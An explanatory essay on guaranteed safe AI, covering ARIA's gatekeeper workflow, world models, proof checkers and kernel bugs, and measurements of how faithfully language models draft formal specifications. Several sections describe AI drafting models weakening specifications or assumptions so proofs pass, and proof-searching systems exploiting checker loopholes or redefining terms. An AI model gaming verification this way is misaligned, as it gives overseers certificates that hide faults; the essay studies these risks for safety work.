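# AI-Built World Models and AI-Drafted Specifications in Guaranteed Safe AI

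## The proposal and the parts of it that AI would write

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for using mathematical proof to keep powerful AI systems within limits. Under these proposals, an AI system may act only after a computer program has verified a proof that the system meets a formal safety specification. The proof holds relative to a mathematical model of the world in which the system acts. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) named the family and grouped several existing research agendas under it.

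The proposals respond to a weakness of testing. Developers mostly evaluate an AI system by trying it on many inputs and asking skilled people to attack it, and both methods cover only a finite number of cases. Dalrymple and colleagues cite ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months before its release, but whose safety precautions users bypassed within a day. Relying on tests means assuming that the system will behave in new cases as it did in the tested ones. A proof covers every case in the world model, including those nobody thought to test, even if nobody understands how the AI system works internally. But the world models and specifications would often be very large, and the proposals depend on AI systems to draft much of them.

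### What the guarantee consists of

Guaranteed Safe AI has three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification is a formal statement of which outcomes in the world model are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative assurance that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the strongest case, this assurance is a proof certificate, data that a simple program can use to confirm that a claim follows from stated assumptions.

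The world model is necessary because harm happens outside the computer. Without it, a verifier can only check rules about inputs and outputs, such as requiring that a slightly altered picture get the same label. To show that nobody gets hurt, the verifier needs a description of each output's effects.

Dalrymple and colleagues set a criterion for each component. The specification should encode the risks that society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must give a quantitative guarantee with respect to the world model. The world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate the real system, meaning that it allows at least every behaviour the system can show.

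"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" also gives the definition in symbols. A policy π assigns a probability distribution over actions to each history of observations and actions. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. It returns a set because, for some quantities, there are no grounds for choosing one distribution over another (Knightian uncertainty). A specification ψ maps a policy and a world model to a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier V computes or estimates. The system counts as guaranteed safe when V(π, m) lies in some permissible set.

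V takes only a policy and a world model, so its result applies to the policy in that model and not directly to the real world. Dalrymple and colleagues accept this and show how to account for it in a simple case. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and there is reason to think that the world model goes wrong with probability at most ε at each step. A proof relative to the model then supports a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the system meets the specification in reality. For 1,000 steps, that is 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million and about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand. The proof is equally valid in both cases, so the value of ε has to come from somewhere else.

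### The gatekeeper workflow

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) sets out a plan for putting this approach into practice. It is the founding thesis of a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK government research funder. The plan describes a "gatekeeper", an AI-built safeguard that models the consequences of another AI system's actions and lets that system operate only within agreed limits.

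1. Engineers take a pre-trained frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available, and fine-tune several copies of it for different jobs.
2. A learned model drafts the specification. It takes part in a dialogue about risks and benefits with groups of stakeholders and turns the result into patches, that is, proposed changes to a quantitative specification.
3. More learned models draft the world model. Some work in dialogue with scientists, some extract mathematical models from published papers, and some propose models from scientific data.
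4. People review the drafts. A version-control system, like the ones programmers use to track changes to code, stores the specification and the world model, and human auditors examine every patch.
5. A learned model becomes the controller. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) adapts a powerful frontier model into a neural network that does the task and lends itself to verification.
6. A learned model searches for a proof. The claim is that for every initial condition C in a family I of plausible conditions, the probability of an unsafe trajectory is at most p per cent. If the search succeeds, it yields a proof certificate.
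7. A proof checker, a small conventional program with its own formal proof of correctness, accepts or rejects the certificate. No learned model takes part.
8. If the checker accepts, the controller can go into service. Stakeholder groups make the final decision, and monitoring continues during operation.

Learned models therefore write the specification, the world model, the controller and the proof. Mistakes in the proof do little harm, because the checker rejects a faulty certificate. It also stops an unsafe controller as long as the specification and the world model are right, because no valid proof of the controller's safety exists. Only human reviewers can catch mistakes in the specification and the world model. Dalrymple limited the models that draft these two to roughly human level and allowed "potentially strongly superhuman" models elsewhere, which seems to mean the proof search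 and the controller. He also required teams of people to audit the world models, because the whole certification takes them as ground truth.

A later revision of *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) loosened the proof step slightly. Besides strict upper bounds on the probability of harm, the revised plan accepts estimates that are certain to be correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, provided that the method also searches adversarially for bad cases. If the programme used such estimates, even this last step would give less than a proof.

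One specification in the thesis shows how much a drafting model would have to get right. It sets a ceiling on the probability that the AI controller harms someone who would otherwise have been fine:

P( some person v is harmed in WorldModel(AIController, ω) and is not harmed in WorldModel(DoNothing, ω) ) < 10⁻⁴

Here ω stands for the circumstances that the model leaves to chance, and both halves of the comparison use the same ω. The formula is short, but it includes the entire world model, and somebody has to define "harmed". An omission in the world model therefore changes the meaning of the specification. If the model cannot represent an injury, for example, that injury never counts as harm.

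Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that this will suffice for AI systems that deal directly with human users, the world economy or sensitive ecosystems. For those systems, they suggest that large language models do most of the work by writing the world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that describes uncertain events. They also rank ways of obtaining a specification from 0 to 7 by how much safety each would give if it worked. Handwritten specifications are at level 3 if they cover a few tractable properties and at level 6 if they cover comprehensive ones. Specifications that AI synthesizes from parts, with people auditing every part, are at level 5. The scale therefore places AI drafting above careful human work on a few properties, but only if the audit works.

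### How ARIA's programme changed

Dalrymple had planned a dedicated machine-learning effort, inside one secure institution, to produce the fine-tuned models for the workflow. By late November 2025 ARIA had stopped choosing a team for the effort's main phase, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explained that every frontier model of the previous twelve months had exceeded his expectations. He now thought many of the abilities he had meant to fund would soon arrive by default, and he wanted to fund a broader toolkit for modelling and verification instead.

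ARIA also dropped a planned second round on cyber-physical systems (software that runs physical equipment) and turned to cybersecurity. The programme's current page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, lists eight projects, with £22 million between them, that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware. Dalrymple became technical advisor, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme since before its launch, succeeded him as director.

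In the new thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann reports that £18 million has moved from fine-tuning to tools. She also thinks timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow is less likely than before, and the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. ARIA is therefore no longer trying to get the world to adopt the 2024 workflow.

Its drafting problem remains after the change and has probably grown. Ammann envisions fleets of AI agents writing formal models, specifications and proofs while a small human team steers and audits, and she does not repeat the limit to roughly human level. She writes that as proof search improves, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". By "trust base" she means the trusted base of a guarantee, which is everything that must be right for the guarantee to hold but that the proof does not establish.

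### A tank and a proof

A tank holds 100 units of water. Water flows in at 0 to 5 units a minute, and an open drain removes 8. A controller reads the level once a minute. If the level is 90 or above, the controller opens the drain until the next reading; otherwise it keeps the drain shut. The specification is that the level never exceeds 95.

The proof must show that a level starting at or below 95 never exceeds 95. Let h ≤ 95 be the level at some reading. There are two cases.

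- If h is below 90, the drain stays shut. At most 5 units arrive before the next reading, so the level stays below 90 + 5 = 95.
- If h lies between 90 and 95, the drain is open. The level changes by at most 5 − 8 = −3 units a minute, so it falls for the whole minute and ends at 92 or lower.

In both cases the level stays at or below 95 throughout the minute and at the next reading. The same argument then applies to every later minute, which completes the proof.

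A program can check each line of this proof, but it can't tell from the proof alone whether 5 is the right number for the maximum inflow. If a storm brings in 9 units a minute, the level rises by 1 unit a minute even with the drain open, so it climbs from 95 to 100 in five minutes, and then the tank overflows. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that inflow never exceeds 5 units a minute, which is false during the storm.

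The specification can be wrong even when the numbers are right. A controller that leaves the drain open forever satisfies "never exceeds 95", but it eventually empties the tank. If the town keeps the water for fighting fires, people would want the specification to rule that out.

### Three conditions behind "the system is safe"

The two failures suggest a way to take apart the claim that a system is safe. Call a behaviour a complete history of what happens, such as the level of the tank at every moment. Let R be the set of behaviours that the real system, with its controller, can show. Let M be the set that the world model allows for the same controller, S the set that the specification accepts, and G the set that people would accept if they saw it. Safety means that R lies inside G. It follows from three conditions:

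- the world-model condition, R ⊆ M: the model allows everything the real system can do;
- the proof condition, M ⊆ S: everything the model allows meets the specification;
- the specification condition, S ⊆ G: the specification excludes everything that people want to exclude.

Together the conditions give R ⊆ M ⊆ S ⊆ G. The storm violates the world-model condition, and the empty tank violates the specification condition. In the probabilistic case, the same structure holds with sets of distributions in place of sets of histories. The conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, since a tank with a faulty model may go years without overflowing because the weather happens to be favorable.

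A machine can check only the proof condition, because M and S are formal objects that a program can take as input. R belongs to the physical world and G to what people want, so a program cannot take either as input. Someone can collect evidence about them, for example by measuring the inflow or talking with the fire service, but that evidence is fallible.

The conditions also trade off against one another, because a wider model makes the world-model condition easier to meet but the proof harder to find. In the tank, 5 is the largest inflow for which the proof works. If the model allowed 6 units a minute, a level just under 90 could reach almost 96 before the next reading, and the claim would be false. A drafting model that had learned in training to produce drafts that lead to successful proofs would therefore have been pushed toward writing 5. It would also have been pushed toward a laxer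 specification, which is easier to satisfy.

### Generalization failure

A generalization failure occurs when a learned system behaves wrongly in cases unlike those it trained on. The standard example comes from Lauro Langosco and colleagues, whose work Dalrymple and colleagues cite. Langosco's team used reinforcement learning to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully and ran to the end, often without collecting the coin. The reward was correct, since it was given for reaching the coin. But getting the coin and going to the end had required the same moves in training, and the agent had learned to go to the end.

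The agent's skill carried over to the new levels, but its goal did not. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in 2022 that this may be a general pattern, with capabilities generalizing further than alignment, meaning a system's pursuit of the aims its trainers intended. Roughly, he reasoned that false beliefs and bad plans lead to failure in any environment, which keeps pushing a system towards competence, while nothing in a new environment pushes a mistaken goal back towards the intended one. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued the opposite in 2024. He thinks it is easier to learn which outcomes people like than how to bring them about, so judgement could generalize further than skill. The dispute is unresolved, and ARIA treats it that way. Ammann's list of unsettled questions includes how well alignment methods will keep generalizing as AI advances, and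 whether it is reasonable to assume that frontier models will stay steerable through 2030.

A drafting model could fail in the same way as the CoinRun agent. It might produce a fluent, consistent model of a city's water supply with an inflow limit taken from a dry decade. Or it might write a careful specification for a quantity that tracked safety in all its training examples but does not in this city. The proof checker would accept proofs built on either draft. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that many machine-learning methods for learning a world model from data are "prone to being confidently incorrect in novel situations".

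Proof was appealing because safety would no longer depend on a learned system behaving well in unfamiliar cases. A proof removes this dependence for the controller, given the world model and the specification. Does the dependence return when AI drafts them?

Dalrymple and colleagues offer three replies to a related objection, that the world is too complex to model well enough. First, a world model can include uncertainty about its own accuracy, which the verifier can take into account, so that the guarantee is only as strong as the model is reliable. That helps if the stated uncertainty is about right, but a drafting model that is confidently wrong would understate it. Second, they argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This may be right, but it doesn't ensure that a drafting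 model will write an accurate one. Third, and more convincingly, they argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. An engineer can read "inflow at most 5" and ask about storms, which is much harder when the same assumption is somewhere in the weights of a neural network. Reviewers can also take their time over a written draft before anything acts on it. Drafting by AI is therefore safer than letting the AI act, provided that someone or something finds the wrong numbers. The tank model has only three or four to check. A model of a national power grid would contain vastly more, and the proposals most need AI for models of that size.

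## What a proof checker establishes and what it takes on trust

The proof checker in the gatekeeper workflow rejects faulty proofs even if a hostile AI system wrote them. But as in the water tank example, a valid proof can still rest on a false assumption or a poor specification.

### Why checking is easier than finding

A formal proof is a list of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. Finding a proof requires choosing those steps, and if a proof needs thirty steps with ten plausible options for each, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences. Once the proof is written, a checker only has to confirm thirty small steps, none of which calls for judgement.

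The Kepler Conjecture shows how checking a proof by machine differs from refereeing it. The conjecture is that no packing of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, about 300 pages long and dependent on several computer programs. After five years of work, the referees could say only that they were 99 per cent certain of it. Hales then started the Flyspeck project to rewrite the proof formally, which took about 20 person-years and ended in 2014. *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (Adams, 2016) reports that the main text comes to about 1.3 billion elementary inferences, which take a computer around five hours to check. A separate batch of some 23,000 inequalities took about 5,000 hours of processing. Checking can therefore use a lot of machine time, but it doesn't require a referee to follow the argument.

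AI systems that search for proofs benefit from the same asymmetry. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI models up to $300 and 72 hours for each of 68 open conjectures from a collection based on questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two of them, in 15 and 16 hours, and the other four settled none. No referee had to verify the two proofs, because the models had to write them in Lean, a proof assistant (a program for writing and checking formal proofs).

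ARIA's programme aims to produce similar certificates for physical systems. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, a formula that gives every state of a system a number, much like its energy. If every possible step lowers the number until the system is at rest, then under mild conditions the system settles down. Finding such a formula by hand may be hopeless for a power grid controlled by a neural network. Ammann wants AI to find it, since checking a proposed formula takes far less work.

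### Small kernels

A proof assistant meets the de Bruijn criterion if it produces complete proofs that a small, independent program can check. Users then don't have to trust the rest of the assistant, however large or buggy it is. The criterion is named after Nicolaas de Bruijn, the Dutch mathematician who in the late 1960s began Automath, one of the earliest systems for checking mathematics by computer.

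Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, explains that even when a proof is too long to read, someone who has read and understood the checker has a reason to believe every proof it accepts. This argument depends on the checker being short. Pollack repeats J Moore's remark that, for years, anyone who wanted to believe the results of the theorem prover NQTHM would have done better to read all the proofs, since the program was longer than all of them together.

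Modern proof assistants concentrate the rules of logic in a kernel, and every proof must pass through it. Adams counted the code in three of them as they stood around 2014, leaving out comments and blank lines:

| Proof assistant | Code that implements the logic | All trusted code, including what reads and prints formulas |
|---|---|---|
| HOL Light | 900 lines | 2,300 lines |
| Isabelle | hard to separate out | about 18,000 lines |
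| Coq (now Rocq) | about 13,100 lines | about 46,600 lines |

The size of a kernel depends on what code one counts. Science News' *How to (really) trust a mathematical proof* gives fewer than 500 lines for the HOL Light kernel, presumably without its supporting code. Lean's kernel has several thousand lines. Metamath is a much simpler system with little more than one rule, the substitution of expressions for variables, and programmers have written complete verifiers for it in a few hundred lines.

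With a kernel of this kind, mathematicians can use proofs from an AI system that is often wrong. Tsoukalas, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran an AI agent on 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems and 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences. It resolved 9 of the Erdős problems and proved 44 of the conjectures. The agent failed on most of them, but its failures cost only money, because the kernel rejects every incorrect proof.

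### Bugs and smuggled axioms

That last claim needs qualifying because kernels have bugs. Adams reports that nearly every theorem prover, including the four most prominent in mathematics, has had a version in which users could prove contradictions, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. One flaw in Coq involved data types with more than 255 constructors. Another, in Isabelle, remained after an attempt to fix an earlier flaw. In HOL Light, the programming language let users change the stored name of a logical constant. Adams used this to change "true" to "false" and prove a falsehood as a theorem, leaving no trace of the change.

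An honest mathematician would be unlikely to stumble on that trick, but training that rewards an AI system for every accepted proof could push it toward such loopholes. Adams's advice that auditors should assume malicious intent therefore suits AI-written proofs well. The main remedy is to run the proof through a second checker written by other people, because a proof that exploits a bug in one is unlikely to pass both. A proof of the checker's correctness also helps, and the gatekeeper workflow calls for one. But Harrison explains in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents a consistent logic of this strength from proving its own consistency. The proof has to use a logic that is stronger in some respects, which people then have to trust.

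A bad proof can also pass the checker by adding an axiom, a statement that the system accepts without proof. Lean normally relies on three axioms. Its placeholder for unfinished proofs adds a fourth, from which anything can be proved, but readers can find it by asking Lean to list the axioms behind a theorem. Engineers can keep reducing the risk from bugs and axioms, which is already small compared with the chance that the statement being proved is wrong.

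### What theorem is it?

Pollack divides the problem of believing a machine-checked proof into two questions, "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?" A machine can check whether the formula follows from the rules, but not whether it means what its author claims, because the second check requires comparing a formal object with an informal idea.

In the water tank example, if the fire service needs at least 20 units in reserve, a drafting model might declare the level h to be a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on) and write the requirement as h − 20 ≥ 0. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 5 − 20 equals 0 and the requirement holds even for an empty tank, whereas in ordinary arithmetic it would mean that h is at least 20. Lean will accept a one-line proof that the controller with the permanently open drain always satisfies the requirement. The proof is correct, and the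 kernel has no bug. The kernel applied Lean's definition of subtraction, and nothing in the file records that the author meant ordinary subtraction.

A small kernel can check proofs because the rules of logic fit into a short program. It couldn't check whether a formal statement says what people meant, because their meaning doesn't fit into such a program. If they wrote that meaning down formally for a machine to compare, someone would still have to check the new version against what they meant.

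Pollack did not find this alarming. A reader of a formal theorem has to examine three things: the statement, any outstanding assumptions, and every definition the statement depends on, directly or through other definitions. The reader can skip the lemmas and any definitions used only in the proof. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is hardly longer in a formal language than in ordinary notation, however long the proof is. The basic definitions come from libraries that many mathematicians use, so errors in them tend to be noticed.

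This reassurance depends on the statement and its definitions being short. The upper limit on harm in Dalrymple's thesis fits on one line, but its definitions include the entire world model, so a reader has to examine that too. For a national power grid, the world model could run to a great many pages that an AI has only recently written and no community has ever used.

Readers also depend on the software that displays the statement. Adams shows a HOL Light theorem that appears on screen as "there is an x such that every y equals x", which is false of numbers. The actual theorem is only that something equals a variable whose name is the string of symbols for "every y: y". Wiedijk (2012), in *Pollack-inconsistency*, turned Pollack's worry about such displays into a test. A system is Pollack-consistent if it can correctly read back the formulas it prints. Passing is a good sign but no guarantee,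 since a system that swapped "true" and "false" in both printing and reading would also pass. Auditors of a world model therefore have to trust the printing code as well as the kernel.

### Erdős problems that changed on the way into Lean

Mathematicians have recently dealt with this difficulty. Thomas Bloom's website erdosproblems.com collects Erdős's questions, and Google DeepMind maintains Formal Conjectures, an open library of formal statements in Lean that includes many of them. AI systems have been working on problems from both.

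In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved a Lean statement of Erdős problem 124. Nguyễn (2025), in *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, opened a discussion of the result on the Lean community's forum. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the statement was right before anyone got excited. Bloom found that Erdős had posed two versions. Aristotle had proved the easier one, from two 1997 problem collections, and the proof apparently had no bearing on the harder one, from a 1996 paper. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it in the collections, but Erdős died in 1996 and cannot be asked. The Lean statement therefore matched a problem Erdős published but may not have matched the one he intended.

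The nine Erdős statements that Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent resolved raise a similar issue. Adamczewski and Bloom traced them to seven problems and judged only four of those unambiguously settled. The agent had settled two of the three parts of problem 12 and only a variant of problem 138. In problem 741, the word "density" allowed three formal statements. The density of a set of whole numbers is the value that the share of the numbers from 1 to N belonging to the set approaches as N grows. That share may never settle on one value, so mathematicians also use an upper density, the highest level to which it keeps returning, and a lower density, the lowest. The agent disproved part of the problem for exact density and proved the same part for upper density. The version for lower density remains open.

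These counts show how much can depend on a definition that looks settled in prose, even in a field where definitions are unusually precise. They do not give an error rate for formalization, because Formal Conjectures deliberately includes parts and variants of problems.

Proof search can also expose a bad statement. In the discussion that Nguyễn opened, Joseph Myers suggested running AI systems on all of Formal Conjectures and reporting any misformalized statements they uncovered. Mathematicians become suspicious when a few lines of Lean solve a problem that has been open for decades. Engineers who want to certify a controller would have less reason to be suspicious of a quick proof, since they were hoping for one.

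### Comparing a proof with a trusted statement

Once someone has settled on the right statement, software can check that an AI system has proved exactly that statement. Adamczewski and Bloom used Comparator, a tool from the organization that develops Lean. It takes a trusted file containing the statement and an untrusted file containing the AI system's proof, and compiles each in isolation. It accepts the proof only if the statements in both files, and all the definitions they depend on, are identical. Otherwise an AI system could, for example, redefine "prime" so that a hard conjecture about primes became trivial. Comparator also rejects any proof that uses an axiom beyond Lean's standard three, and it runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

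Comparator is designed to withstand a submitter who is trying to cheat. Adamczewski and Bloom list the kernel, the sandbox and Comparator itself as what remains trusted. The statement being proved must also be trusted, and they supplied it as a trusted input from the start. Fifty of their 68 statements came from Formal Conjectures, and Bloom chose among the variants where there were several. An automatic pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom reviewed each of them. Conditions for this were about as favorable as they get, because Bloom had spent years on these problems and the statements were short and concerned familiar objects.

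As a further precaution, some mathematicians keep AI away from the statement. When Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to formalize a proof for Erdős problem 367, he wrote the final statement by hand "to guard against AI exploits", according to an account excerpted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*. Guaranteed safe AI generally can't take this precaution, because people would then have to write the world model by hand. In the gatekeeper workflow, a tool like Comparator could stop the proof-searching AI from swapping in an easier specification after the audit. But if a drafting model wrote the trusted copy and the auditors missed a mistake in it, the tool would require proofs to use the mistaken specification.

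### From models to machines

A mathematical claim like Fermat's Last Theorem is about numbers, so a proof of the right formal statement settles it. A proof about a computer or a power grid also needs the world-model condition to hold.

In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that a correctness proof relates a program to a model, and that there is no comparable theory of how the model relates to the world. He recalled how an American early-warning system reported a Soviet missile attack in October 1960 after its radar in Greenland picked up the rising moon. A proof that the radar software met its specification would not have helped if nobody had thought to put the moon in the model.

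The philosopher James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). He distinguished an algorithm, a logical structure, from a program that makes a physical machine do things. People can prove theorems about the algorithm, but they learn what the machine will do only from experience, so deduction alone can never guarantee its performance. The article provoked angry replies from computer scientists, some of whom thought he was attacking a claim that no serious researcher made. Fetzer was right as a point of logic, but verification is still useful because engineers have good evidence about how processors behave, and a proof lets them turn that evidence into a conclusion about a program.

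Pollack accepted the same limit in 1997, writing that "we can never completely model the world". He did not consider it serious for his purposes, because he was asking only whether a formal system proves a theorem. People who rely on a gatekeeper need to know what will happen in the physical world, so they can't set the limit aside.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds applies this to guaranteed safe AI in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs against general properties. He distinguishes four levels: properties that should always or never hold, a specification of what the system does, the implementation that does it, and reality, which is what people ultimately care about. Each gap between neighboring levels causes problems for formal methods. For example, verifiers sometimes treat a neural network's floating-point arithmetic, which rounds,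 as exact arithmetic on real numbers, and he considers the resulting conclusions irrelevant to the network that runs.

Hatfield-Dodds's example of the largest gap is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should have to prove that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He thinks this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. "Safe for humans" is easy to say, but at present nobody could write the specification or the world model behind it.

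He argues that the guaranteed safe AI framework moves the problem around without solving it. Someone still has to argue that the world model matches the world, and he would rather people spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why. This is a fair description of the trusted base, but threat modelling also rests on assumptions, and it leaves people to judge whether the system behaves well under them, which a proof would settle. The value of the proof depends on whether the remaining assumptions are easier to examine than the system was, which is clearly true for the tank but clearly not for the DNA synthesizer.

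ARIA's thesis of May 2026 concedes much of this when it remarks that trust concentrates in specifications and assumptions. Ammann adds that how much help people can get from AI in this work "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are", even though the programme's approach assumes that nobody has to trust them blindly. She also says that people who did not do the verification themselves need good reason to believe that the proof concerns the system in front of them, and a proof checker does not give them that reason. If a regulator holds a valid certificate for one version of a controller and the operator has since installed another, the certificate does not cover the version that is running.

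## How AI drafts specifications and how often they match the intent

In the gatekeeper workflow, a drafting model writes the formal statement that a controller's certificate proves. Researchers have begun to measure how well language models write such specifications, mostly for short programs, because a program and its tests give them something to compare a specification with. In one recent experiment about a quarter of the drafts matched the requirement, and in another more than 95 per cent did. The results differ mainly because the researchers gave the models different inputs and scored the drafts differently.

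### What each kind of specification leaves to a learned system

The kinds of specification on the 0-to-7 safety scale of Dalrymple and colleagues differ in how much they leave to a learned system.

| Level | Kind of specification | What a learned system has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Everything, since nothing else limits the AI system |
| 1 | A pool of people judges safety by intuition | Nothing in the specification, because people do the judging |
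| 2 | Rules in natural language, which a black-box AI system interprets | The meaning of every rule in every new case |
| 3 | Handwritten formulas for a few tractable properties | Nothing |
| 4 | Logical formulas in which neural networks stand for some human concepts | Whether a concept such as "person" applies to what is in front of the system |
| 5 | Formulas built from parts that AI writes and people audit | The draft, except for mistakes that the auditors catch |
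| 6 | Handwritten formulas for comprehensive properties | Nothing |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything people might want, in all contexts | Unclear, because the scale does not say who would write it |

At levels 2 and 4, the learned system remains part of the specification while the AI system is in use. Suppose a delivery robot must keep away from people. At level 2, a language model determines what keeping away requires in each situation. At level 4, a formula sets the distance, and a neural network is used only to identify people. If the network fails to recognize someone in a wheelchair, the robot can satisfy the formula and still hit them. At level 5, a model writes the definitions once, and people can read them before the robot is used.

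The draft may have to be very accurate. "Harm" is hard to define, so a drafting model will often use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can match people's judgements well in normal situations but stop matching them once a capable system optimizes for it. This is Goodhart's law, the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Partly for this reason, they want specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it has no reason to keep optimizing.

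They are also wary of learning specifications directly from data about human preferences. Even an unlimited amount of most such data would fit many different reward functions, and people generally can't read the learned function. An auditor can at least read the formulas a language model writes.

### From a requirement to a formula

In most experiments, the model writes a contract for a program, made up of a precondition that describes what the program may assume about its inputs and a postcondition that describes what must be true when it finishes. If the program has a loop, the verifier also needs a loop invariant, a statement that holds before the loop starts and after every pass. The requirement determines the precondition and postcondition, while the invariant is only a step in the proof.

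A typical drafting pipeline works like this:

1. The researchers give a language model the requirement in ordinary language, usually with the program's code and sometimes with tests.
2. The model writes a precondition, a postcondition and any invariants in a formal language.
3. A parser checks whether the draft is well formed.
4. A verifier combines the draft with the code and works out which logical claims must hold for the program to meet its contract. Automatic solvers then try to prove each claim within a time limit.
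5. If a proof fails, the verifier's error messages go back to the model, which revises the draft.
6. The loop stops when every proof succeeds or when the model has used up its attempts.

A proof can fail in step 4 because the specification is wrong, the program is wrong, or the solvers aren't strong enough. The error messages often don't show which. The model changes the specification anyway, because its task is to write the specification.

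### How repair can spoil a specification

Suppose that the programmer of the water tank's controller typed 92 instead of 90 as the level at which the drain opens. A level just under 92 can now rise by 5 units before the next reading, to almost 97. The specification says that the level never exceeds 95, so the proof fails, as it should. A drafting model that is trying to make the proof succeed has several ways to do it:

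- It can change 95 to 97. The specification then describes what the faulty controller does.
- It can replace the limit with the claim that the level never falls below zero. This is true but has nothing to do with overflowing.
- It can add a precondition that at most 3 units flow in each minute. The level then stays below 92 + 3 = 95, but the guarantee covers only dry weather.

The proof checker would accept a proof of any of these. The right response is to leave the specification alone and report a fault in the controller, but a loop that stops only when the proof succeeds cannot end that way.

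More repair can't help, because the three conditions for safety can't all hold when the controller is faulty. A proof requires M ⊆ S, so the specification must accept everything that the model allows. If the controller is faulty, M contains some behaviour outside G, the set that people would accept. S must contain that behaviour too, so S ⊆ G is false. Every specification that a faulty controller provably meets is therefore unfaithful. The added precondition avoids this only by shrinking M, which makes the world-model condition fail when it rains.

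Changing the invariants does not weaken the specification, because the verifier checks them too and a false one only makes the proof fail. A safer pipeline would fix the precondition and postcondition before the model sees any error messages, and let it revise only the invariants. The auditors in the gatekeeper workflow are a similar barrier, but there could still be pressure to weaken the specification if people responded to each failed proof search by asking for another patch.

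### Programs that may be wrong

Many earlier studies gave models correct programs and counted every successful proof as a good result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested what happens when the program may be wrong. They collected 1,403 C programs that people had written for 500 programming contest problems. Of these programs, 500 were correct and 903 were incorrect, and the average length was 33 lines. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote contracts for them, and the verifier Frama-C tried to prove that each program met its contract.

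On the correct programs, Frama-C verified 23 per cent of the drafts when the models saw only the code, 18 per cent when they also saw the requirement, and 9 per cent when they saw the requirement and only the program's first line, which names its inputs and outputs. It verified a much smaller share of drafts for harder programs. From the code alone, GPT-5.5 wrote contracts that Frama-C verified for three quarters of the programs without loops but only 14 per cent of those with nested loops.

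Giving the model the requirement as well as the code can make its specification harder to prove. In one problem, the program must count the cells in a diamond-shaped figure that grows by a layer at each step, and it returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition. Frama-C proved it at once, but would have done the same if the programmer had got the formula wrong. When GPT-5.5 was also given the requirement, it defined the figure layer by layer. That version is closer to the requirement, but its proof needs induction, which the solvers could not do by themselves.

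For the 903 incorrect programs, Wang and colleagues gave the models both the requirement and the code without telling them that the code was faulty. Verification against a faithful specification should fail for these programs, because they don't meet the requirement.

| Result on the 903 incorrect programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct: fails verification and fits the requirement | 235 (26.0%) | 222 (24.6%) | 219 (24.3%) |
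| Wrong: fails verification but doesn't fit the requirement | 156 (17.3%) | 103 (11.4%) | 109 (12.1%) |
| Misled: passes because it follows the faulty program | 27 (3.0%) | 48 (5.3%) | 36 (4.0%) |
| Weak: passes because it asks too little | 6 (0.7%) | 35 (3.9%) | 33 (3.7%) |
| Unclassified | 303 (33.6%) | 82 (9.1%) | 116 (12.8%) |
| Not well formed | 176 (19.5%) | 413 (45.7%) | 390 (43.2%) |

Misled and weak specifications are the dangerous ones for someone who relies on certificates, because they let a faulty program through. They made up 185 of 2,709 attempts, or about 7 per cent, and 111 of the 185 were misled. Few of the correct programs passed either. GPT-5.5's contracts let through 126 of the 500 correct programs and 33 of the 903 incorrect ones, so about one in five of the programs verified were faulty. With either of the other two models, about half were. These shares depend on the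 mix of programs, which contained almost two faulty ones for every correct one.

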